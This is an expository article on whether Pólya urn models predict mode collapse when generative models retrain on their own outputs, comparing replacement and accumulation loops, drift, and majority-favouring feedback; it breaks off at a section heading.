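# Do Pólya urns predict mode collapse when generative models retrain on their own outputs?

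## What happens when a model is trained on its own outputs, and what counts as collapse?

A generative model is a program that learns the patterns in a collection of examples, its corpus, and then produces new examples of the same sort, such as text or pictures. People publish much of this output, so developers who gather the next corpus from the web pick some of it up. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) found pictures by four earlier image generators in LAION-5B, a public image collection used to train Stable Diffusion. Other developers train on model output deliberately. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report that the makers of Olmo 3, an open family of language models, tuned one branch on about 2.3 million worked answers written by two other models.

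Model collapse is the usual name for several kinds of damage that may follow when a model is trained on its own outputs for many rounds. A Pólya urn, a simple random process from probability theory, might predict one of these, mode collapse, in which the corpus starts with several kinds of output but after enough rounds consists almost entirely of one.

### The loop

Developers train a model on a corpus, sample from the model (draw outputs at random with the probabilities it has learned), put the samples into the next corpus and train again. Each round is called a generation. Some experimenters train a new model from scratch each time, while others fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further.

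Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 short stories by human authors, of which 550 end happily and 450 end badly. The two kinds of ending are its modes. Here a mode means any distinct kind of output, such as a topic, a style, an answer to a question or a class of image, rather than a peak of a distribution, as it does in statistics. A mode's share, x, is the fraction of the corpus that belongs to it, so happy endings start at x = 0.55.

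Now suppose that a model trained on these stories writes 1,000 new ones and slightly favours the more common ending, so that 600 of them end happily. The effect on the corpus depends on what the developers do with the old stories. In a replacement loop, they discard the old stories and train each generation only on the outputs of the previous one, so x rises to 0.60. In an accumulation loop, they keep all the old stories and add the new ones. The corpus then has 1,150 happy endings out of 2,000, and x rises only to 0.575.

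The gap widens with time. After nine batches the pile holds 10,000 stories. If the tenth batch's share of happy endings is five points above the pile's, adding it raises x by less than half a point. In a replacement loop, it would raise x by the full five. The 1,000 human stories remain in the pile, though they make up a smaller share of it with each batch.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, note that researchers generally regard accumulation as more realistic than replacement. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that replacement is unrealistic because nobody deletes the internet after a training run. Actual practice is more complicated than either loop, since developers also add new human writing, filter out what they don't want, and may train on only a sample of the accumulated data.

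Measuring a mode's share of the outputs requires a rule for which outputs belong to it, and a loose rule can mislead. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained an image model for six rounds on small pictures of clothing and accessories, with bags as the rare mode. They added random noise to some of the outputs before feeding them back. At the end, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had made recognisable bags less typical and caused the classifier to label other items as bags, so counting labels alone would have missed the loss.

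### What researchers have called collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, with some papers switching between them without notice. Three define collapse as a rise in test error, which is a model's average error on real data outside its training set. One counts any rise, another only a catastrophic rise, and the third only a rise that continues without limit. The other five are variance that shrinks towards zero, the loss of rare outputs, the disappearance or blurring together of modes, the appearance of outputs unlike anything in the real data, and a change in how much a model improves with extra data. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (December 2025) still found no general definition in the field.

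These can occur independently. Suppose three of the 1,000 stories are in verse. If the next batch contains none, a replacement loop has probably lost verse for good, but the split between happy and unhappy endings may still be 55 to 45. The happy stories could also grow alike until they all end with the same wedding, and the unhappy ones until they all end with the same funeral. Variance would nearly vanish without changing x. The grammar might also decay equally in both kinds of story, which would raise test error but again leave x unchanged. In mode collapse, by contrast, each story is as well written as before, but x climbs from 0.55 towards 1.

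Test error is especially poor at detecting this last case. For language models, it is usually measured as the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) of real text. Suppose a model writes both kinds of story as well as before but now ends 90% of them happily, up from 55% in the original corpus. Its extra error on that corpus is 0.55 ln(0.55/0.90) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.10), or about 0.41 per story. For a 300-token story, that is 0.0014 per token, which is too little to notice on a training chart. A proof that test error stays bounded therefore doesn't rule out a large change in x.

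As of early 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work that connected the definitions of collapse not based on test error to the choice between replacing and accumulating data. They expected no runaway growth in test error under realistic conditions, but they did expect future models to lose some real modes and rare outputs. They could not say how many or how fast.

Different definitions of collapse have led researchers to interpret the same result in opposite ways. In one experiment with generated faces, Alemohammad and colleagues found that the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted this as a failure. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) took the same curve as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because they defined collapse as error that grows without limit.

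### Narrowing in one round

People also use "mode collapse" for a loss of diversity that involves no retraining loop. After the main training run, developers usually fine-tune a language model on example answers and then apply preference tuning, in which people or other models compare answers and training makes the preferred ones more probable. A single pass through these steps can greatly narrow the model's output. Karouzos and colleagues drew sixteen answers per prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. The two models that had gone through every step kept 38% and 34% of the original model's diversity of meaning, and the effective number of distinct answers among the sixteen fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

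Fine-tuning reduced diversity more than preference tuning did there. In the branch trained on worked answers from two other models, fine-tuning removed 62% of the original diversity and preference tuning only 4%. In the other branch, whose data came from more varied sources, the figures were 38% and 23%. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, likewise found that answers to open-ended questions were already very similar after fine-tuning, before any preference learning.

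Preference tuning has its own bias, though. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that, when people disagree, a tuned model can produce the majority's favourite far more often than the majority's share would justify. If 55% of readers like happy endings, the model may end nearly all its stories happily.

Tuning can also restore diversity. The second Olmo branch started from the first, whose output was already narrow, and regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity during fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's diversity towards its target.

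One round of tuning makes the model lopsided but leaves the corpus at 55 to 45, so developers can still go back to that corpus and train a balanced model. In a retraining loop, the lopsided outputs become the corpus. The next model is trained on them, and any bias of its own adds to the existing one.

### The first experiments, and what came after

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They then had the model continue each 64-token passage in the collection with 64 tokens of its own. The next generation trained on those continuations, and so on through nine generations. This was a replacement loop, but the program searched for highly probable continuations instead of sampling them at random.

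Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, was 34 after training on the original text. It rose by 20 to 28 points when none of that text was kept for later generations, but only a little when every generation's training data included a random tenth of it. Later generations increasingly produced text that the first model rated as probable, along with some passages that it would almost never have produced. In the ninth generation, one continuation of a text about church architecture turned into a list of jackrabbits by tail colour.

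Shumailov and colleagues distinguished early collapse, in which rare outputs go missing, from late collapse, in which the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. They proved that a replacement loop with a finite number of possible outputs must eventually produce only one of them, even if the model copies its corpus without bias. They also proved that when a bell curve is repeatedly fitted to samples from the previous one, its variance shrinks to zero and its distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues later pointed out that this distance grows because the curve's centre drifts, not because its variance shrinks.

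Alemohammad and colleagues worked mostly with images and scored quality and diversity separately. They trained one type of image model on 70,000 photographs of faces and another on 60,000 handwritten digits, then compared three training loops. When each generation trained only on the previous one's unfiltered samples, quality and diversity both fell within five generations. When each generation trained on the original faces and the outputs of every earlier model, both fell more slowly. When each generation also trained on enough new real data, the decline stopped.

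The digits show that one kind of collapse is easily mistaken for another. By the tenth generation of the first loop they were illegible, and on a map of the images the ten clusters had merged into one. But the experimenters told this model which digit to draw, so no digit had displaced the others; all ten had degraded together. A toy simulation in the same paper is closer to mode collapse proper. Its data formed 25 separate clusters, which the loop gradually lost over 2,000 generations.

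Later work reached different conclusions, mainly by changing the training loop. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulating data limited test error, while replacing it did not. Turgeman and Tirer proved that, for a bell-curve model with accumulation, the estimate eventually converges to the truth if any fixed fraction of new real data is added, however small. Yet Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse. Part of the conflict again comes from different definitions of collapse, because synthetic data can slow a model's convergence to the truth without preventing it. A more important limit of the bell-curve results here is that a bell curve has only one peak, so no proof about it can show one mode taking share from another.

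An urn holds 55 red balls and 45 blue ones. One ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour, so each draw makes that colour slightly more likely next time. Some urns of this kind settle at a mixture of colours. Others favour the leading colour more strongly and lock in, meaning that they eventually add only one colour. Which features of a training loop would make it lock in the same way?

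## What happens to the modes when nothing favours the majority?

The simplest assumption about a training loop is that the model copies its corpus without preference. If 55% of the stories end happily, each new story has a 55% chance of ending happily. The shares still move, because a batch of 1,000 stories rarely contains exactly 550 happy ones. What the developers do with the old stories determines whether these random changes stay small or add up to a collapse.

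### The plain Pólya urn

The mathematicians F. Eggenberger and George Pólya described the urn in 1923. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007), Pólya wanted to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things.

Suppose an urn starts with one red ball and one blue one. The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is, the ball goes back with another red one, so the urn now holds two reds and one blue, and the second draw is red with probability 2/3. The chance of two reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blues in a row are equally likely, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After two draws, the urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls out of four. In general, after n draws, every possible number of red balls has probability 1/(n + 1). Although this urn starts half red, it is as likely to end up near 90% red as near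 50%.

The order of the draws does not affect their probability. Red, red, blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and blue, red, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12.

On average, the share of red doesn't change. Suppose the urn holds N balls and a fraction x of them are red. The next draw adds a red ball with probability x, so the expected number of red balls afterwards is Nx + x. The urn then holds N + 1 balls, so the expected share of red is (Nx + x)/(N + 1) = x. Probabilists call such a quantity a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value.

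The share of red balls is a martingale confined between 0 and 1, so it converges, but its limit is random. If the urn starts with a red balls and b blue ones, the final share p follows a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). With one ball of each colour, the density is flat. With more balls of each colour, it peaks near the starting share x and has variance x(1 − x)/(N + 1), where N is the starting number of balls.

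For the urn that starts with 55 red balls and 45 blue ones, the standard deviation of red's final share is about 5 percentage points. Red ends up with between 45% and 65% in about 95 urns out of 100, and blue finishes ahead in about 16. If the urn starts with 550 red and 450 blue, the standard deviation falls to 1.6 points, and blue finishes ahead less than once in a thousand urns.

The early draws largely determine the outcome, but how many draws count as early depends on the size of the starting corpus. If the urn starts with N balls, the first n draws account for a fraction n/(n + N) of the variance in the final share. With two starting balls, the first ten draws account for 83% of the variance. It takes 1,000 draws to account for half of it when the urn starts with 1,000 balls.

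In *A Note on Polya Urns*, Janson (2025) proves that the colour with more balls at the start has a positive chance of staying ahead after every draw. If the urn starts with 55 red balls and 45 blue, that chance is about two in three. But neither colour ever takes over the urn, because each colour's final share lies strictly between 0 and 1.

Pemantle notes that researchers in several fields rediscovered the random limit of the plain urn and that economists called it "lock-in", but this means only that a colour's share settles at an arbitrary value, such as 61%. Mode collapse needs a stronger kind of lock-in, in which the urn ends up adding only one colour. The plain urn never does that, so it predicts a lasting imbalance, which may be large if the urn starts nearly empty, but no collapse.

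### Accumulation loops as urns

An accumulation loop with an unbiased model works the same way. Sampling a story from the model is like drawing a ball, and adding the story to the corpus without removing anything is like returning the ball with another. We can compare other loops with the urn using the response function, f(x), which is the probability that a new item belongs to a mode whose current share is x. In the plain urn, f(x) = x.

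The result holds for any number of modes, since one mode can be treated as red and all the others as blue. For example, three of the original 1,000 stories are in verse. If new stories arrive one at a time, verse ends up with between about 0.06% and 0.7% of the pile in 95 runs out of 100. It could lose four-fifths of its share or more than double it, but it doesn't disappear.

Real loops add outputs in batches. All the stories in a batch come from the same model, so the earlier ones can't affect the later ones, and the happy share varies less between runs than when stories are added one by one. Adding b new stories to N old ones moves the share b/(b + N) of the way from its old value to the batch's share. If 1,000 new stories join the original 1,000 as a single batch, the standard deviation of the happy share afterwards is 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 if they join one by one and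 the model is updated each time. With endless batches of 1,000, the standard deviation of the final share is about 1.3 points, compared with 1.6 for the one-by-one urn. Happy endings would finish near 55% in practically every run.

With batches, a rare mode can go missing for a while. The first batch has a 5% chance of containing no verse. But the three original poems stay in the pile, so the next model can still write verse. The chance that ten batches in a row contain none is about 1 in 6,600.

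Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proves a similar result for two standard toy models without discrete modes. In one, each round draws M points from a bell curve, adds them to the earlier points and fits a new bell curve to them all. The centre of the curve is a martingale and settles at a random value. The expected variance shrinks by a fraction 1/(Mk²) in round k, and these fractions fall quickly enough to limit the total loss. With M = 100, the curve keeps 98% of its original variance on average, however many rounds follow. In the other model, linear regression, the fitted parameters are also a martingale that converges, and the expected test error stays bounded. Almost the same calculation works for two modes. In a pile made of equal batches of M, the expected value of x(1 − x) also shrinks by a fraction 1/(Mk²) when batch k arrives.

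All of this requires f(x) to equal x exactly, which no real model will satisfy. Pemantle describes a variant, Friedman's urn, in which a small departure from this condition changes the outcome. Suppose each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one ball of the other colour. The share of red then converges to 1/2 wherever it began, rather than to a random limit. Urns that slightly favour the leading colour can instead fill up with that colour.

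The urn can take a very long time to approach its limit, though. In this version of Friedman's urn, the distance from 1/2 shrinks so slowly that halving it takes about 2^500 times as many draws. Over any feasible number of draws, the urn would be indistinguishable from a plain one. A tiny departure from f(x) = x can therefore change the eventual outcome completely and still make no practical difference, so we can't learn anything about training from a proof about the limit unless we also know the timescale.

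### Replacement loops

Now suppose the developers discard the old stories and train each generation on n new ones. If happy endings make up a share x of one corpus, each new story ends happily with probability x, independently of the others. The number of happy endings in the next corpus therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin.

Population geneticists call this process the Wright-Fisher model. In their version, a population has n copies of a gene, and each copy in the next generation descends from a randomly chosen copy in the present one. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, points out that the match is exact for a model that learns only word frequencies. Random change that favours no mode is called drift.

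The expected share again stays where it is, so x is still a martingale, but the random steps differ in size. A single story, counted as 1 if it ends happily and 0 if not, has variance x(1 − x), so the average of n independent stories has variance x(1 − x)/n. For 1,000 stories at x = 0.55, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points in one generation. The first batch in the accumulation loop moved the share by half as much, and each later batch moves it by less, whereas the steps in the replacement loop don't shrink as the generations pass.

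A mode can also vanish if none of the n stories belongs to it, which happens with probability (1 − x)^n. This probability is about 1 in 10^260 for unhappy endings, at 450 in 1,000 stories, but 5% for verse, at 3 in 1,000. Once verse is gone, its share is zero, so the next model never writes any.

Eventually, all the modes but one disappear. From any mixture there is some chance, however small, that the next generation contains only one mode, and the retraining repeats indefinitely. Once one mode makes up the whole corpus, which is called fixation, the others can't return without outside input. Shumailov and colleagues proved this result.

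Each mode's chance of taking over equals its starting share. The share of happy endings is a martingale, so its expected value stays at 0.55. The share ends at either 0 or 1, so it must end at 1 with probability 0.55. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves this result for any number of modes. Verse, for example, has a 0.3% chance of becoming the only kind of story left. Unhappy endings have a 45% chance of beating happy ones, so the majority wins less reliably than people tend to assume when they hear "mode collapse".

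The time this takes also follows from the variance. On average, x(1 − x) falls by a fraction 1/n in each generation, so with n = 1,000 it takes about 693 generations to halve. By a standard approximation from population genetics, the expected time to fixation is −2n[x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)], or about 1,380 generations for happy and unhappy endings. From an even split, it would be about 1.4n generations.

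So if the model copies its corpus without bias, the accumulation loop is a Pólya urn and keeps its modes. The replacement loop is not an urn, and it loses modes even though none is favoured, because each generation learns only from the previous generation's output and carries over its sampling error in full. In the accumulation loop, the earlier data dilutes that error.

Seddik and colleagues ran simulations that separate these two effects. Their toy language model chose among 52 next tokens, and each generation learned from ten samples. They ran each version of the loop 100 times for 500 generations. When the ten samples came from the last few generations instead of only the last one, collapse took longer but still happened. When the samples came at random from all the earlier generations, including the original data, diversity fell at first and then levelled off, and only one of the 100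 runs produced a model that could output just one token.

That last version is effectively a batch urn. The pool of past generations keeps growing, so each new generation counts for less. With a fixed-length window, each new generation keeps the same weight, and the original data eventually drop out. The modes can therefore survive training on a small sample if it is drawn from a pool that keeps all the data.

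### How fast drift removes a mode

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) gives the most useful result for rare modes. If a mode has λ items in the original corpus, the probability that it survives k generations of replacement is at least 1 − exp(−λg), where g depends only on k and lies between 1/k and 3/k. The value of g is 1 when k = 1, and each further generation replaces g with 1 − exp(−g). For a rare mode in a large corpus, the bound is close to the true probability.

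For the three poems among 1,000 stories, the formula gives these figures:

| Generations | Chance that verse survives | Average number of poems where it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 61% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 40% | 7.4 |
| 100 | 6% | about 50 |

The last column shows how the average can stay the same while the mode dies out in many runs. After 100 generations, the expected number of poems across all runs is still three, but many corpora contain no verse and a few contain a great deal of it. Tracking only the average share would not reveal this loss.

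A mode's survival time grows roughly in proportion to the number of items it starts with. A mode with three items has an even chance of lasting seven generations, and one with 30 has an even chance of lasting about 85. The total size of the corpus makes little difference. A topic with three documents in a corpus of a billion is about as likely to disappear as three poems among 1,000 stories, provided that each generation is as large as the original.

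Suresh and colleagues checked the formula on simple language models that predict each word from the few before it. They trained these on Wikitext-2, the Wikipedia collection that Shumailov and colleagues used, and generated a million tokens in each generation. The number of distinct tokens that survived stayed close to the predicted range, even for models that look at several previous words, a case the proof doesn't cover.

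Seddik and colleagues prove that the expected time until only one mode is left is at least of order n generations and at most of order n². With 550 happy and 450 unhappy stories, their bounds are about 990 and 494,500 generations. The estimate of 1,380 from population genetics is near the bottom of this very wide range. Their simulations, with n between 10 and 400, also suggest a time roughly proportional to n.

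The two groups draw different conclusions from the same binomial process. Suresh and colleagues emphasise that forgetting is slow, since n is very large in practice and common words would survive many rounds, while Seddik and colleagues warn that collapse can be quick. They disagree mostly about what n should count. In Seddik and colleagues' model, n is the number of training examples that follow one context, and even a large corpus may contain only a handful of examples for any given context.

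Suppose the 1,000 stories answer 100 prompts, ten stories to a prompt, and the endings for each prompt are split about evenly. If the model learned the endings for each prompt separately, n would be 10, and after about 14 generations all the stories for a given prompt would end the same way. Some prompts would produce only happy endings and others only unhappy ones. The corpus would still be fairly balanced, so a count of endings across it would not reveal the collapse, but a user who gave the same prompt twice would get the same kind of ending both times.

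Neural networks carry patterns over from one context to another instead of learning each prompt separately. This should make the effective n larger than ten, though neither paper measures by how much. Seddik and colleagues retrained a small GPT-2-style network on Shakespeare, one character at a time. When each generation was trained only on its predecessor's text, its predictions moved further and further from those of the first model. This is consistent with drift, but a systematic error in training could produce the same result.

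For large modes, drift and bias can be told apart by the size of the change. Over ten generations of 1,000 stories, drift moves the share of happy endings by about 5 points in a typical run. With a million stories per generation, the change is about 0.16 points. If a common mode gains 20 points in ten generations with samples that large, unbiased sampling is not a believable explanation.

### Growing samples and biased models

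A replacement loop can also escape collapse if each generation is sufficiently larger than the last. Xu, He and Cheng (2025) calculate the growth needed in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*. They treat the model's estimate as a random walk that takes one step per round of training, with smaller steps for larger samples. For the centre of a bell curve with variance 1, the expected squared error is the sum of 1/n over all rounds, where n is the sample size in each round. This sum grows without limit if the sample size stays the same. If the sample size in round t grows like t^(1+s), for any s above zero, the sum is finite and the estimate stays near the truth, provided the first sample is large enough.

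They prove that this growth rate is enough for a broad class of unbiased estimates. They also simulated three common distributions, starting from 100 real samples and running 2,000 rounds. The errors kept growing when the sample size stayed constant, but levelled off when it grew like t^1.1.

Each generation reduces the expected value of x(1 − x) by a fraction 1/n, so some diversity survives in the long run only if the same sum, of 1/n over all generations, is finite. Ott finds the same condition for the variance of a bell curve under replacement.

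Linear growth is therefore too slow to prevent collapse in a replacement loop. A replacement loop that uses 1,000 stories in the first round, 2,000 in the second and 3,000 in the third will eventually collapse, because it redraws the entire corpus every round. An accumulation loop whose corpus grows at the same rate will not, because it reuses its old stories and only the newest 1,000 add fresh sampling error.

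But here again the limit alone is misleading. In the growing replacement loop, the expected value of x(1 − x) would take about 2^1000 generations to halve, so that collapse is not a practical concern. Meeting the theorem's condition would also require a lot of data. With growth like t^1.1 from a base of 1,000 stories, round 2,000 would need more than four million stories.

Bias is much harder to overcome than random error. Xu and colleagues compare two ways of estimating the centre of a bell curve that have the same average squared error in any one round. One averages 100 samples, while the other averages 200 and then adds a constant of about 0.07, always in the same direction. Random errors partly cancel, so after 100 rounds the first estimate has typically moved by about 1 in each dimension. The constant errors add up, moving the second estimate by about 7.

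If the bias shrinks as samples grow, larger samples can still limit its effect, but they must grow faster. For example, a bias proportional to 1/√n requires samples to grow faster than t². Xu and colleagues note that if the bias stays the same at every sample size, no schedule prevents collapse. A model has this kind of bias if 55% of its training stories end happily but it has a 60% chance of writing a happy ending. A larger batch would only bring the share of happy endings closer to 60%.

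## When does reinforcement tip an urn into one colour?

A model that learns from 55% happy endings and then writes 60% won't necessarily go on to write 100%, because its bias might shrink or even reverse as happy endings become more common. To predict where the corpus ends up, we need to know the response function f(x) at every share.

Hill, Lane and Sudderth studied this general problem in 1980. In their urn, the next ball is red with probability f(x), where x is the current fraction of red balls. The plain urn has f(x) = x, but f can take many other shapes. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews the theory and its applications, including market shares, growing magnets and the spread of new words.

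### Where the share settles

On a graph of f(x) against the current share x, the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) marks the points where f(x) = x. Where the curve of f lies above this diagonal, the new balls have a higher average share of red than the urn, so adding them raises x on average. Where the curve lies below the diagonal, adding new balls lowers x on average. In an urn with N balls, the expected change in x from one draw is (f(x) − x)/(N + 1).

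The share can therefore settle only where the curve meets the diagonal. If f is continuous, the share always settles at one of these points, though chance may decide which.

Suppose the curve crosses the diagonal at x = 0.5 with a slope of 0.8. If the urn drifts up to 60% red, only 58% of the new balls are red, which pulls the share back down. If it drifts down to 40%, 42% of the new balls are red, which pulls the share back up, so the crossing attracts the share. With a slope of 1.2, 62% of the new balls would be red when the urn is at 60%, and 38% when it is at 40%, so the share would move further from 0.5. In general, a crossing attracts the share if the slope is below 1 and repels it if the slope is above 1.

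An urn can't stay balanced at a repelling crossing, even if it starts exactly there. Pemantle proves this by showing that random draws keep moving the share off the crossing and the bias then carries it away. The urn has some chance of settling at each attracting crossing in the middle of the graph. If there are several, a few early draws can determine which one it reaches.

In the plain urn, the curve of f is the diagonal itself. The two meet at every share with a slope of exactly 1, so only the random draws move the urn. This puts the plain urn on the border between two kinds of behaviour. If the curve is slightly flatter than the diagonal where they cross, the crossing attracts the urn, and if it is slightly steeper, the crossing repels it.

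The slope also determines how quickly the share settles. Near an attracting crossing, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/N^(1 − slope). With a slope of 0.5, the urn must grow fourfold to halve the gap, and with a slope of 0.9 it must grow 1,024-fold. The Friedman urn described earlier approaches balance so slowly because its slope is 999/1,001. Each new ball changes the share less as the urn fills. Ke and Meng (2026), in *Exact log-odds representation and mean-field criticality of a growing social group model*, point out that one newcomer changes a group of ten by about 10% but a group of a million by about one part in a million.

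We can use the same graph for a replacement loop. There the new corpus has a share of f(x), give or take sampling error, so x moves all the way to the curve in one generation instead of gradually. As long as f rises with x, the same crossings attract and repel, but each generation now multiplies the gap between x and a nearby crossing by roughly the slope of f there. Sampling error doesn't fade in this loop, so the share keeps fluctuating around an attracting crossing.

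### Power feedback

One simple way to favour the majority is to make each colour's chance proportional to its share raised to a power α, called the feedback exponent. The response function is then

f(x) = x^α / (x^α + (1 − x)^α).

At x = 0.55, an exponent of 2 gives red a 59.9% chance, almost exactly the bias in the story example, while an exponent of 1.1 gives it 55.5%. Sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a language model favours its likelier outputs, works as an exponent of this kind.

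The curve meets the diagonal at 0, 1/2 and 1, and its slope at 1/2 is α. If α is below 1, the even split is stable and the two ends are unstable, so the urn moves towards equal numbers of each colour. If α is above 1, the stability is reversed and the urn moves towards a single colour. *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Lipowska and Lipowski, 2018) describes the plain urn, where α = 1, as the transition between these two regimes.

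For α above 1, the urn ends in a monopoly, with one colour eventually receiving every new ball. Suppose blue stays at k balls while red makes up the rest of an urn of N. The chance that the next ball is blue is then roughly (k/N)^α. The sum of these chances as N grows is finite when α is above 1, so blue may well never gain another ball. When α = 1, the sum is infinite, so another blue ball is certain to arrive eventually.

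If an urn starts with one ball of each colour and α = 2, there is a 54% chance that every later draw repeats the colour of the first. In the plain urn, the chance that the first n draws all match is 2/(n + 1), which falls towards zero as n grows. With α = 2, the losing colour's balls stay in the urn, so the winner's share approaches 100% but never reaches it.

Power feedback is a form of majority-favouring selection, meaning any step that gives the more common mode more than its present share because it is more common. Nothing in this urn offsets that advantage, so any exponent above 1 leads to monopoly. An exponent of 1.001 does so as surely as an exponent of 2, though it takes far longer.

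Content-based selection favours a mode regardless of its current share. Suppose α = 1 but each red ball counts one and a half times as much as a blue one. The curve then lies above the diagonal everywhere between the two ends, so red's share approaches 100% wherever it started. Blue still turns up, but more and more rarely.

When both kinds of selection are present, the content preference moves the tipping point, and Franchini gives a formula for the shift. If red has the same advantage of one and a half and α = 2, the tipping point drops from 50% to 40%, so blue can still win a large urn if it starts with more than 60%. If α is only 1.1, the tipping point is 1.7%, and red wins from almost any starting share. With weak feedback, the winner therefore depends mostly on which colour the rule prefers, but an existing lead matters more as feedback gets stronger.

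A corpus may also behave like many linked urns rather than one, as in the earlier example, where the endings for each prompt could drift separately. Xia (2026), in *The Phase Transition for Domination in Two Interacting Urns with Power Reinforcement*, analysed two urns with α above 1. Each draw for an urn depends on the combined contents of both urns with probability p, and otherwise on that urn's contents alone. If p is small, one urn may end up mostly red and the other mostly blue. Above a critical value of p, the same colour always takes over both.

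When α is only slightly above 1, this critical value is about 0.69 × (α − 1). At α = 1.1, only about 7% of draws need to depend on the combined contents. Xia proved that the critical value does not always rise with α, even though stronger feedback reinforces each urn's own leading colour more. A share of 31% is enough at α = 3 but not at α = 2.5.

Lipowska and Lipowski saw a similar split in simulations with α = 2, in which thousands of agents chose between two words for the same object. When any agent could talk to any other, one word soon spread to the whole population. When the agents sat on a square grid and talked only to their neighbours, almost every agent settled firmly on one word, but the word differed between areas and these differences persisted. Each word's average share across the whole population remained near 50%.

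### The majority of three balls

In a rule that economists have used to model buying decisions, each new customer asks three earlier customers what they bought and copies the majority. In the urn version, we draw three balls, returning each before the next draw, and then add a ball of the colour that came up at least twice. The chance of three reds is x³ and the chance of exactly two is 3x²(1 − x), so

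f(x) = 3x² − 2x³.

An urn that is 55% red gains a red ball with probability 57.5%. Near an even split, the probability of gaining red changes 1.5 times as fast as the share of red, so the urn tends to move away from an even split. Pemantle shows that the urn always ends up at one colour or the other.

Now suppose customers follow the majority of their three with probability p and otherwise buy the other product. The response function becomes

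f(x) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)(3x² − 2x³).

The slope at the even split is now 1.5 × (2p − 1), which is above 1 only if p is above 5/6. If customers go against the majority more than one time in six, the market returns to an even split, even if they are still far more likely to follow the majority than oppose it. For example, if p = 0.8 and red has 55% of the urn, only 54.5% of the new balls are red.

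With p = 0.9, red's chance at 55% is 56.0%, so its lead grows. But the lead doesn't grow all the way. At 90% red, only 87.8% of the new balls are red, which brings the share back down. The urn settles where the curve meets the diagonal, at about 85% for one colour and 15% for the other. Franchini's formula for these stable shares gives the following figures:

| Chance of following the majority | Slope at the even split | Leader's final share | Other colour's final share |
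|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.90 | 50% | 50% |
| 85% | 1.05 | 69% | 31% |
| 90% | 1.20 | 85% | 15% |
| 95% | 1.35 | 94% | 6% |
| 99% | 1.47 | 99% | 1% |
| 100% | 1.50 | 100% | 0% |

The urn has an ordering transition at p = 5/6. Below that value, a balance between the colours is stable. Between 5/6 and 1, the stable states have one colour in the lead and the others surviving at a lower share. This is dominance rather than fixation, because at p = 0.9 the next ball added to an all-red urn still has a 10% chance of being blue.

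The size of the surviving minority depends on where the errors occur. In the rule above, the customer learns the true majority and sometimes goes against it. Franchini also describes a version in which the customer misreads each of the three balls independently and then follows the apparent majority. The transition is again at an accuracy of 5/6. But at an accuracy of 90%, this version settles at 94% and 6%, compared with 85% and 15% under the first rule, because when most balls are red it usually takes two misreadings to produce a blue majority.

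### Errors and outside input

If the customer asks only one earlier customer and copies that choice with probability p, the slope is 2p − 1 at every share. This is below 1 for any p below 1, so even a tiny error rate eventually restores balance. Copying without errors gives the plain urn, which has no bias towards the majority, so nothing offsets the errors once they are introduced.

In Ke and Meng's model, a group has two types of member, and candidates of both types apply in equal numbers. A candidate joins only if m randomly chosen members all approve. Members approve of their own type and reject the other, except that each judgement is wrong with probability η. If η = 0, the group grows as a plain urn when m = 1 and as an urn with power feedback and α = m when m > 1.

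An error rate of η changes the slope at the even split from m to m(1 − 2η). The group keeps a leading type only if the error rate is below 25% with two judges, or below 33% with three. With one judge, any errors eventually lead to an even mix, even though all the founders belong to the same type.

The same multiplication applies to a weak power urn. With α = 1.1, an error rate of just over 4.5% brings the slope below 1. A bias that would lead to monopoly on its own may therefore have no lasting effect if the process that adds new items is slightly noisy. This applies only to errors that replace one colour with the other, because mistakes that leave the colour unchanged, such as clumsy sentences in a story that still ends happily, don't alter f(x).

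A steady supply from outside can also keep the urn balanced. Franchini describes two investors who compete for each new unit of wealth. They split a fraction r equally as wages, and the rest goes to one of them at random, with odds that follow the power rule. The slope at the even split is α(1 − r), so when α = 2, wages must make up more than half of all new wealth to keep the investors level in the long run. When α = 1.1, about 9% is enough.

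### Growing magnets

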